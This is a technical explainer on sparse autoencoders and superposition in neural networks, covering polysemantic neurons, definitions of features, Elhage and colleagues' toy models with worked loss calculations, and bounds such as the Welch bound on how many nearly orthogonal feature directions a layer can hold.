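# Sparse autoencoders and the search for individual features: the work involved and the case for more features than dimensions

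## Neurons, directions and features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to split that activity into separate parts that a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations. The parts researchers look for, called features, are roughly the separate properties of the input that the larger network represents, such as whether a text is in Arabic script or whether a picture contains a dog's snout.

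The search would be easy if every neuron in a network stood for one such property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that early work looked at single neurons and found some in image models that matched recognisable visual concepts. Many others matched nothing in particular, and researchers turned to patterns spread over several neurons. Sparse autoencoders came out of that shift. The usual case for them rests on the claim that a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions. That claim is disputed, and the dispute depends on a few words that authors use in different ways.

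### What a layer produces

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For example, a layer of three neurons might receive the numbers 1 and 2 from the layer before. Each neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights, which are learned in training, and adds up the results. The first neuron, with weights (1, 1), gets 3. The second, with weights (−2, 0.5), gets −1, and the third, with weights (0, 1), gets 2. Each neuron then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, to its sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With the ReLU, this layer's output is (3, 0, 2).

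That list is the activation vector. Its length, m, is the layer's number of dimensions, here three. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every position in the text. Real layers are far wider. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose about the simplest language model they could, and its single layer of neurons had 512 of them.

An activation vector is also a point in a space with m dimensions. With three neurons, the first neuron's axis is (1, 0, 0). A direction is any arrow of length one, so each axis is a direction, and so is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which combines the first and third neurons. Multiplying this direction by the activation vector (3, 0, 2) entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the vector reaches along it: 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. This operation, the dot product, also shows whether two directions overlap. For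 (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, −0.6) it gives zero, so they are orthogonal (at right angles) and don't overlap. For (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the first neuron's axis it gives 0.6, so they partly overlap. A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all orthogonal to one another.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "neuron" only for coordinates of an activation vector that the architecture makes special, typically by applying a nonlinearity to each one separately. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, have no such coordinates. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next weights would give different numbers but the same model, so it makes no sense to ask what any single coordinate means. The question does make sense in a ReLU layer, because ReLU sets negative values to zero in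 each coordinate separately. This gives training some incentive to align features with neurons, but does not guarantee that they will align.

### A polysemantic neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). To test whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share, such as roundness or sheen, the group used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a blend of the three. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Such neurons make it hard to trace a computation from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five,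 the one connection between them stands for 25 that nobody can examine individually.

Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One of the 512 neurons in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. How common such neurons are depends on how one tests for them. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent.

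That figure probably overstates the problem, since a neuron can be hard to explain briefly because it tracks one property that the explainer has no word for. A commenter on the post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a unit that tracks entropy. Its activation rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher wrongly labels it polysemantic. Neurons can also be useful units of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as those of sparse autoencoders, and they trace the causes of a model's behaviour directly through neurons.

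### What counts as a feature

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that are called features: a neuron, a direction, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (the set of directions it learns) and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). There are three ideas of what a feature is behind this list, and the same layer can have different features depending on which idea is used.

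The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a function of the input that returns a single number. Elhage and colleagues consider "any function of the input" as a definition but find it too broad, because it would include "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. Requiring that people understand the property is too strict, because it would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might have learned but no chemist has described. They loosely define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to apply, since the network being studied is seldom large enough.

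Other authors use "feature" for the direction inside the layer. This is convenient because one can compute with a direction, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes dictionary elements as the dominant meaning of the word today. But if each direction is a feature by definition, the experimenter chooses how many features the layer has. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on the same 512-neuron layer. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) avoids this problem by distinguishing the pattern in the input, the vector along which the layer encodes it, and the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present.

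The third idea is that a feature must be something the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. An example from Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, shows why prediction alone may not be enough. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape: red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square. A red square produces (0, 1, 0, 0). A probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one named property. In this layer, a probe would detect "red" perfectly by adding the first two numbers. But each neuron represents a coloured shape rather than a colour, and Olah doubts that the layer should be credited with a "red" feature.

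Interventions reveal more than probes, but they still leave questions open. Researchers have found a direction they can use to push a language model towards or away from refusing a request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

The Alignment Forum post states that its author has no good definition of a feature and knows of none in the literature. The least committal definition is a property of the input that researchers suppose the network represents. Researchers can then test whether the property has a direction and whether the network's output depends on it. Under this definition, a unit of a sparse autoencoder is only a candidate for a feature.

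### The linear representation hypothesis

What connects properties of the input to directions in a layer is the linear representation hypothesis. For a layer that represents n features, it holds that

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where a is the activation vector, fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input (zero if the feature is absent) and dᵢ is that feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues add a constant vector to the right-hand side, which stands for the layer's resting state. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear.

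There are decent reasons to expect neural networks to represent properties as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is multiplication and addition, and if a property has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step with weights that point the same way. Elhage and colleagues argue that a nonlinear format would take extra layers to decode and would generally be inefficient. They also cite a well-known result on word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives "queen", though they note that the result has critics.

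By itself, however, the formula excludes almost nothing. Every activation vector is already a sum of neuron activations times neuron axes, so anyone free to choose the features can satisfy the formula by choosing the neurons. It becomes a real claim only once someone has independently specified which properties count as features, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Bricken and colleagues describe a case where this mattered. Li and colleagues found an apparent counterexample, in which features did not correspond to directions, and Nanda and colleagues then found another interpretation under which they did. This may support the hypothesis, or it may show how easily the hypothesis can accommodate apparent counterexamples.

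### Two features turned by 45 degrees

The formula also allows the directions to lie at any angle to the neurons. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrates this with two features in two dimensions. If the features are "is in French" and "mentions a dog", and French has the direction (1, 0) and dog the direction (0, 1), then each neuron has one meaning. A text with a French value of 2 and no dog gives (2, 0), an English text with a dog value of 1 gives (0, 1), and a French text about a dog gives (2, 1).

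Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. French becomes (0.71, 0.71) and dog becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The same three texts produce (1.41, 1.41), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 2.12). Both neurons respond to both features, and a researcher who inspected them one at a time would report two polysemantic neurons. Yet the dot product of the two directions is still zero. Taking the dot product of (0.71, 2.12) with the French direction gives back 2, and with the dog direction 1, up to rounding. Nothing has gone missing. (A ReLU neuron cannot output −0.71, so in a ReLU layer this code would also need a constant added to both neurons, which a readout can subtract again.)

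Olah calls a rotated code like this a trivial kind of distributed representation, because the geometry is unchanged. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* addresses whether training produces such codes, using small toy experiments on tasks such as computing absolute values. The network had enough neurons for an error-free solution that lined up with the neurons, but training mostly got stuck at a small error. Much wider networks did reach zero error, but their neurons were still mixed. The author has no demonstration from a real model, and thinks a shortage of dimensions probably does explain a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons people observe.

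### Four separate claims

Discussions of polysemantic neurons often conflate four claims about a layer: that its neurons are mixed, that its feature directions overlap, that its features outnumber its dimensions, and that some readout can recover the feature values. The rotated pair has mixed neurons but no overlap. Directions can also overlap when there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose French has the direction (1, 0) and dog has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If both features have the value 1, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8), and a readout along French's own direction returns 1.6. The extra 0.6 is interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. A better readout, the first neuron minus 0.75 times the second, removes the interference and gives exactly 1.

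A layer can also mix features beyond recovery. Bricken and colleagues consider one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though its output is the same for A and B.

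| Layer | Neurons mixed | Directions overlap | More features than dimensions | Values can be read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | no | no | no | yes |
| Two neurons, the same directions turned by 45° | yes | no | no | yes |
| Two neurons, directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One neuron that fires alike for two features | yes | yes | yes | no |

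Some of the claims imply others. If more than m features have directions in a layer of m neurons, at least two directions must overlap and at least one neuron must be mixed. The reverse implications do not hold, so a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for anything in the columns to its right. No row of the table has four yeses. A layer with four would show superposition in the strong sense, with more readable features than dimensions. Authors differ on the weaker cases. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires overlap and a single readout that recovers every feature to a set accuracy, and the third row already meets it.

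Many neurons in trained networks look polysemantic, and it is unclear what their layers store. A layer may store many more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions that later layers can still separate because few features are active at once. The large feature counts may instead come from the method, since a sparse autoencoder can fill however many directions its designer allots, even if the network has few features. Some features may also be shapes that span two or more dimensions rather than single directions, like the circles and lattices that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites from work on toy models.

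## The argument that a layer holds more features than dimensions

The idea of overlapping features is older than any demonstration of it in a neural network. The earliest version that Elhage and colleagues know of concerns word embeddings. Sanjeev Arora's group (not the Arora and colleagues who study circuits of neurons) suggested that the vector for a word with several senses, such as "bank", may be the sum of one vector per sense. They then described embeddings as sums of a few "atoms of discourse" from a large set. Meanwhile, researchers studying image networks kept finding polysemantic neurons like the one for cats and cars. A natural guess was that other neurons active at the same time determine which meaning applies. That guess grew into the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues trace to *Zoom In* and set out to demonstrate in 2022.

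### Too many properties, most of them absent

The argument starts from the number of things a model could usefully represent. A general vision model could benefit from recognising every species and every manufactured object, and a language model from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models contain information about little-known people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons. Neuroscientists raise the same point when they debate "grandmother neurons", single cells that each represent one familiar person.

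Almost all of these properties are absent from any one input. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most tokens (words or pieces of words) don't refer to Martin Luther King. If each neuron in a layer of 512 represented a single property, the layer could represent only the 512 most useful ones, and its predictions would be worse whenever any other property came up. If the layer uses overlapping directions instead, it can represent more features, and they interfere mainly when they occur together. Two independent features that each occur once in a thousand tokens occur together once in a million. Mathematicians have also shown that high-dimensional spaces have room for very many nearly orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that trained networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones.

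A network that stores information about many obscure people does not necessarily have a direction in a layer for each of them, because it can distinguish them by combining a few features. Twenty yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish about a million people. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point with an example from neuroscience, in which four features for shape and four for colour cover sixteen coloured shapes without any superposition. The argument for more features than dimensions therefore depends on there being a great many useful properties that are not combinations of more common ones.

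### The toy model, step by step

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so Elhage and colleagues built a small network whose features they had chosen and studied how it learned to represent them.

Each input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies this list by a matrix W to get an activation vector of only m numbers:

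a = Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

This is the linear representation formula again, with xᵢ as the value of feature i and column Wᵢ of the matrix as its direction. The only difference is that Wᵢ can have any length. A length near zero means the network has dropped the feature.

The network then has to rebuild all n values from those m numbers. It takes the dot product of the activation vector with each Wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. The whole readout is

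x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the weighted squared error, summed over features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ represents how much an error in feature i would reduce performance on a real task. The group varied the sparsity, the importances, the sizes n and m and, in some runs, how often features occur together. They also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

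In a run with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. With dense inputs, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four features, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, followed the same pattern. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so as sparsity rose further. At every sparsity, the linear version kept only as many features as it had dimensions, always the most important ones.

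### Two features on one axis

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. For simplicity, assume each feature has the value 1 when present, and each is present independently with probability p. The first feature has weight 1, the second has weight −1, and both biases are zero. The activation is then x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Features present | Probability | Activation | Readout | Squared error |
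|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The only errors come when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected total error is 2p². A network that keeps the first feature and ignores the second makes an error of 1 whenever the second is present, which costs p. With p = 0.01, sharing costs 0.0002 and dropping a feature costs 0.01, fifty times as much. (The network could always guess the dropped feature's average value instead of zero, but this only reduces the cost to 0.0099.)

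Without the ReLU, this advantage disappears. Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.0099, and the activation has twice that, half from each feature. A linear readout can only multiply the activation by a number and add a constant. For the first feature, the best multiplier is ½ and the best constant is p, so the readout returns 0.51 when only the first feature is present and −0.49 when only the second is. Half of each feature's variance remains unexplained. The two errors add up to 0.0099, the same as if the network dropped one feature and guessed its average. Changing the weights to favour one feature raises the other's error by as much as it lowers the first's. The ReLU readout has an error of only 0.0001 on each feature, so it explains about 99 percent of the variance. More generally, according to Shi and colleagues, the unexplained fraction vanishes for a ReLU readout as the two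 features become rarer, while a linear readout never gets it below half for both features at once.

The same calculation shows how importance affects the best arrangement. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is (1 + I)p² from sharing, Ip from dropping the second and p from dropping the first. At p = 0.01, sharing gives the lowest loss for any I between 1/99 and 99. At p = 0.2 the range shrinks to between ¼ and 4, and at p = 0.5 it disappears. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, discarded the worst of each ten, and found similar regions with fairly sharp borders between them. They compare these borders to phase changes, such as ice turning to water, because the best solution switches abruptly when the losses of two arrangements cross.

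In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for a network without biases and found another arrangement. When both features are common and important, the two weights can be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. Each readout then returns the average of the two values, so the network stores both features but mixes them together. Overlap in a trained network can therefore mean that the network has failed to keep two features separate.

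### Three features in a plane

With three features and two dimensions, the network can place the directions 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, 0.87), W₃ = (−½, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. If only the first feature is active, with the value 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the readout is exactly (1, 0, 0). This works for any single feature at any strength.

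When two features are active, each lowers the other's readout. If the first two both have the value 1, the readout is (½, ½, 0). If the first has the value 1 and the second 0.2, the first reads 0.9 and the second reads 0, because its dot product, 0.2 − 0.5, is negative. If all three are equally active, the three arrows add up to the zero vector. The activation is then the same as for an input with none of the features, so no readout could distinguish the two.

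If each feature is present at value 1 with probability p, the expected error of the triangle is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, or about 0.00015 at p = 0.01. Keeping two features and dropping the third gives an error of 0.01. Giving one feature its own dimension and putting the other two on the remaining axis gives an error of 0.0002. The triangle does slightly better because it spreads the interference over three pairs of features, and two features present at the same time only partly cancel.

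Elhage and colleagues explain the general pattern by splitting the loss into two parts. For a linear network the loss has roughly the form

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as more features reach full length. The second rises with every overlap, whatever its sign, and in a linear network it always cancels out the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU readout and only one feature active, at the value 1, the second sum becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now cost nothing. Small positive ones cost nothing either if the bias is negative enough to push them below zero. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but these inputs become rarer as sparsity rises.

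### Pairs, triangles, pentagons

When all features are equally important and equally rare, minimising this loss resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges that repel one another settle on the surface of a sphere. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 dimensions and found regular shapes among the directions. To sort them, they measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

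Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. (The paper writes Dᵢ, but this report uses C, for capacity, because D is the number of latents.) Each feature in an opposed pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = ½, each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and a dropped feature gets 0. The shares can't add up to more than m, and Elhage and colleagues found that they add up to roughly m when the packing is efficient.

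| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ | none |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ | none |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | ½ | none |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ | yes |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | ⅜ | yes |

The networks used opposed pairs over a wide range of sparsity. This may be because opposed pairs give a space of m dimensions 2m directions, the most it can hold without any two overlapping positively. Adding more directions causes false readings. In a pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature at full strength makes both of its neighbours read 0.31. A bias of −0.45, with longer vectors to compensate, would remove these readings, but a feature at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5.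 The trained networks ended up with only a slight negative bias.

Larger shapes were often made of smaller ones at right angles to each other. With five features in three dimensions, the networks formed a triangle, whose features had a share of ⅔ each, and an opposed pair at right angles to it, whose features had a share of ½ each. The five features could instead have formed a double pyramid with a share of 3/5 each. Features in the triangle can't interfere with features in the pair, which limits how many errors can add up on one input.

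In a follow-up that Elhage and colleagues describe in an update to the paper, Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research treat the layer as having m units of capacity to divide among its features. If each further bit of capacity improves a feature's reading less than the previous bit did, it is best to give many features a partial share, set so that the next bit would be worth the same for all of them. If returns grow instead, it is best to give some features a full dimension and the rest nothing. In the Redwood model, returns diminish when features are sparse, and a single calculation accounts for dedicated, shared and dropped features. The shape of the returns also depends on the nonlinearity, and Redwood found that different activation functions gave quite different phase diagrams.

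*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reruns the toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions as a control, since every feature should then get its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, 82 percent of features in the sparsest runs appeared to share dimensions, but after 8,000 steps none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. This confirms that a shortage of dimensions causes the sharing in the toy model, but also shows that overlap in an undertrained network may have nothing to do with a shortage.

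Some of Bal's other results need correcting because the paper's formula for a feature's share of a dimension leaves out the rescaling of Wᵢ to length one. Bal describes a new regime of "diffuse sharing" in which 160 features in 20 dimensions are all well represented, yet each has a share of only about 0.08. The features have a mean squared length of about 1.40, and multiplying by that raises the share to about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that an even split would give. This looks like ordinary superposition spread evenly. The same omission would explain why Bal finds that all 160 features have a dedicated dimension when the inputs are dense, which is impossible with 20 dimensions.

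### Importance and frequency

Sparsity doesn't guarantee that a layer represents every feature. Bal trained a network with 32 features and 8 dimensions at 95 percent sparsity, with each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before. It represented 22 features well and dropped the ten least important. Features can be lost even when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies that case and distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but the network still drops some features, from full representation, in which it keeps them all. Which one has the lowest loss depends on the data and on the width of the layer. Under partial representation, some useful properties of the input would be missing from the layer, and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary couldn't recover them.

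How often a feature occurs also affects the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of equal features, each active on 5 percent of inputs, and changed the frequency of one of them. The others moved away from it as it became more common and closer to it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network with the lowest loss dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposed pairs instead of a pentagon.

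### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same picture. This affects the two features on one axis, because their error is 2 whenever both are present, so the expected error is twice the probability that they appear together. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, the expected error is 0.0002 for independent features, zero for features that never appear together and 0.02 for features that always do. In the last case, sharing the axis is worse than dropping one of the features.

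In trained networks with two pairs of features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occurred together ended up at right angles, while features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there wasn't room for right angles, so the features in each pair lay side by side. When one active feature causes a false reading of its neighbour, the error does less harm if the neighbour is usually active too.

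When the layer has even less room, the network merges the two features in a pair and stores only their combined strength, (a + b)/√2. In the experiment with three pairs, no pair had merged when features were active on less than about 5 percent of inputs, and all three had merged once that share reached about 25 percent. The features in a merged pair cannot be isolated from each other, because the layer has a single direction for both and does not store the difference between them.

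When features are correlated, a researcher who looks at a narrow set of inputs can also miss superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and all of the overlap was between the sets. Similarly, someone who tested a layer only on pictures of animals might conclude that it has no more features than dimensions.

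### Computing with shared neurons

Everything so far concerns how a layer stores features. The layer in these experiments, like a word embedding, has no neurons in the strict sense, because the ReLU comes only at the readout. Elhage and colleagues needed a layer with its own nonlinearity to link superposition to polysemantic neurons.

They first added a ReLU to the middle layer and still trained the network to rebuild its input. With ten features and five neurons, when features were common, each either got its own neuron or was dropped. In the sparsest runs, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. But the middle ReLU only hinders this task, and the network avoids it where possible, which the group considers a serious weakness of the model.

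In their better test, the group trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, with input values now between −1 and 1. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so it needs two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. With dense inputs, each neuron served one feature. When features were active on 1 percent of inputs, some neurons served a single important feature and others a mixture of less important ones. At 0.1 percent, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The networks were computing a nonlinear function for more features than they had neurons.

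Some features shared a neuron unevenly. A neuron might take in one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, then pass the result to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right size, since 2 × ½ = 1, but the first reaches the second's output at strength 4, while the second reaches the first's at ¼. Another neuron suppresses the second output when the first feature would disturb it, and the output's ReLU removes what is left.

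Some of the mixed neurons in this experiment may have a cause other than a shortage of dimensions, since the toy networks in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* developed mixed neurons on the same task without a shortage. But the neurons went from pure to mixed when only the sparsity changed and the network and task stayed the same, which does point to superposition.

### What the toy model builds in

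Elhage and colleagues explicitly assume that features in the data are sparse, outnumber the neurons, and differ in importance. Their design adds further assumptions: the input is a list of separate features, a linear map gives each one a direction, and the loss rewards the network for reconstructing all of them. A sceptic can object that this setup presupposes the result, since a real language model is trained to predict the next token and is not given a list of features to preserve.

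Elhage and colleagues make a fairly modest claim for the toy model. They wanted to know whether a neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions at all, and write that if it couldn't, the superposition hypothesis could be "comfortably dismissed". They argue that superposition is the ground truth about the toy model, not just a convenient way to describe it afterwards. The assumptions don't guarantee superposition. The linear network stores only m features on the same data, and the ReLU network does the same if the features are dense. Researchers from Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results.

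This answers the charge of circularity for the toy model, but not the sceptic's doubt about language models. The experiments show that if a layer's loss depends on more sparse features than the layer has dimensions, training can find a shared code for them. They give no evidence that a language model's loss depends on that many features, because the experimenters built that condition into the toy model.

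Superposition is also not always the best design. Penalizing activity in the middle layer removes it from the toy models but raises the loss. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer later gave modified toy models enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity and changed how training starts. They report, in a comment published by Elhage and colleagues, that each neuron then had one meaning and that, at least in some limits, this may not raise the loss. Elhage and colleagues also note that the real constraint on a large model is computation, and that designs which run only a few of their neurons on each input may need less superposition.

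Elhage and colleagues base their case for real networks on their resemblance to the toy models. Both have pure and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. The toy models also predict more mixing where features are rarer. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, which detect more specific things. In language models, the first layer of neurons is extremely polysemantic, and the group suggests that it may have to separate rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. These observations fit the prediction, but the group already knew of them when it built the model, and other causes of mixed neurons could produce some of them. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They are much less sure about the pentagons and other regular shapes, which they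 describe as almost "too elegant to be true".

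## How many features fit in a layer and can be read back

The tightest packing in the toy models fits eight features into three dimensions. A language model with a separate feature for every person mentioned in its training data would have to pack them far more tightly. Whether that is possible depends on how much features can overlap and still be read back.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m orthogonal directions, but exponentially many if they may overlap slightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* by choosing directions at random. A coin flip sets each coordinate to 1/√m or −1/√m, so every direction has length one. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of m terms of size 1/m. About half of the terms are negative, so they mostly cancel, and the sum typically has a size of around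 1/√m, or 0.044 in 512 dimensions.

The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is below n²e^(−mμ²/2). For n up to e^(mμ²/4), that probability is less than 1, so at least one sequence of coin flips produces n directions with no overlap above μ.

In 512 dimensions with μ = 0.3, the formula guarantees about 100,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions m squares the number of directions, so 1,024 dimensions give about 10 billion. Lowering the allowed overlap μ to 0.2 reduces the guarantee to only 167 directions in 512 dimensions, fewer than the 512 orthogonal ones. Shi and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a 1984 lemma by Johnson and Lindenstrauss. By this lemma, one can map n points into a space of order log n dimensions while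 barely changing the distances between them. Such a map keeps n orthogonal directions nearly orthogonal.

### The Welch bound

Some overlap is unavoidable once n exceeds m. Welch proved in 1974 that among n directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this is √(3,584 / (512 × 4,095)), or about 0.041.

The proof uses the n × n table of dot products between the directions. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to n. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the table has rank at most m, and the squares of its entries must therefore add up to at least n²/m. In the example, that is 32,768. The diagonal accounts for 4,096, so the squared overlaps must add up to at least 28,672. Spread evenly over the 16.8 million off-diagonal entries, that is 0.0017 each, which makes the size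 of each overlap √0.0017, or about 0.041. If the spread is uneven, the largest overlap is larger than that.

Adding more directions barely raises the Welch bound, which is 0.044 for a million directions in 512 dimensions. The bound therefore sets a minimum for the overlap but doesn't limit the number of features.

Closeness to this minimum is not evidence that training arranged a set of directions well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows this with a related minimum, for the average squared interference under the best linear readout. Seven sets of random directions came within 0.05 percent of it, while forty matrices from trained models, 24 of them sparse autoencoder dictionaries, were between 0.6 and 20 percent above it. Even a useless arrangement can have the lowest possible average squared overlap. This happens when 1,024 features share 512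 neuron axes, two to an axis, although no readout can distinguish the two features on an axis.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and no two feature directions overlap by more than μ. The interference when reading out any one feature along its direction is then at most kμ. At the Welch minimum of 0.041, ten active features can cause an error of up to 0.41. With 25, the error can exceed 1, which is enough to make an absent feature look fully present.

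These worst cases require every overlap to contribute with the same sign. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel, and interference typically grows with the square root of the number of active features, reaching about 0.13 for ten and 0.41 for a hundred.

This method guarantees an error below ε only if the overlaps stay below ε/k. Since the largest overlap can't be much smaller than 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, the layer needs on the order of k²/ε² dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that this limit applies to only one method of guaranteeing accuracy, and that a different readout might need fewer dimensions.

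### Reading back with a sparse solver

If activations had unlimited precision and the readout could be any function, one dimension could store any number of features. The number 0.101 could mean that the first and third features are present, and further digits could store further features. Real activations have limited precision, but storage is still not the main constraint. If each of 512 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the layer can hold 4,096 bits, while specifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits.

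Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few weighted sums of them. The classical result, from Candès, Tao, Donoho and others in 2006, is that on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions is enough for a practical decoder to recover exactly every list of n feature values with at most k active features. Of all the lists that would produce the observed activation vector, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

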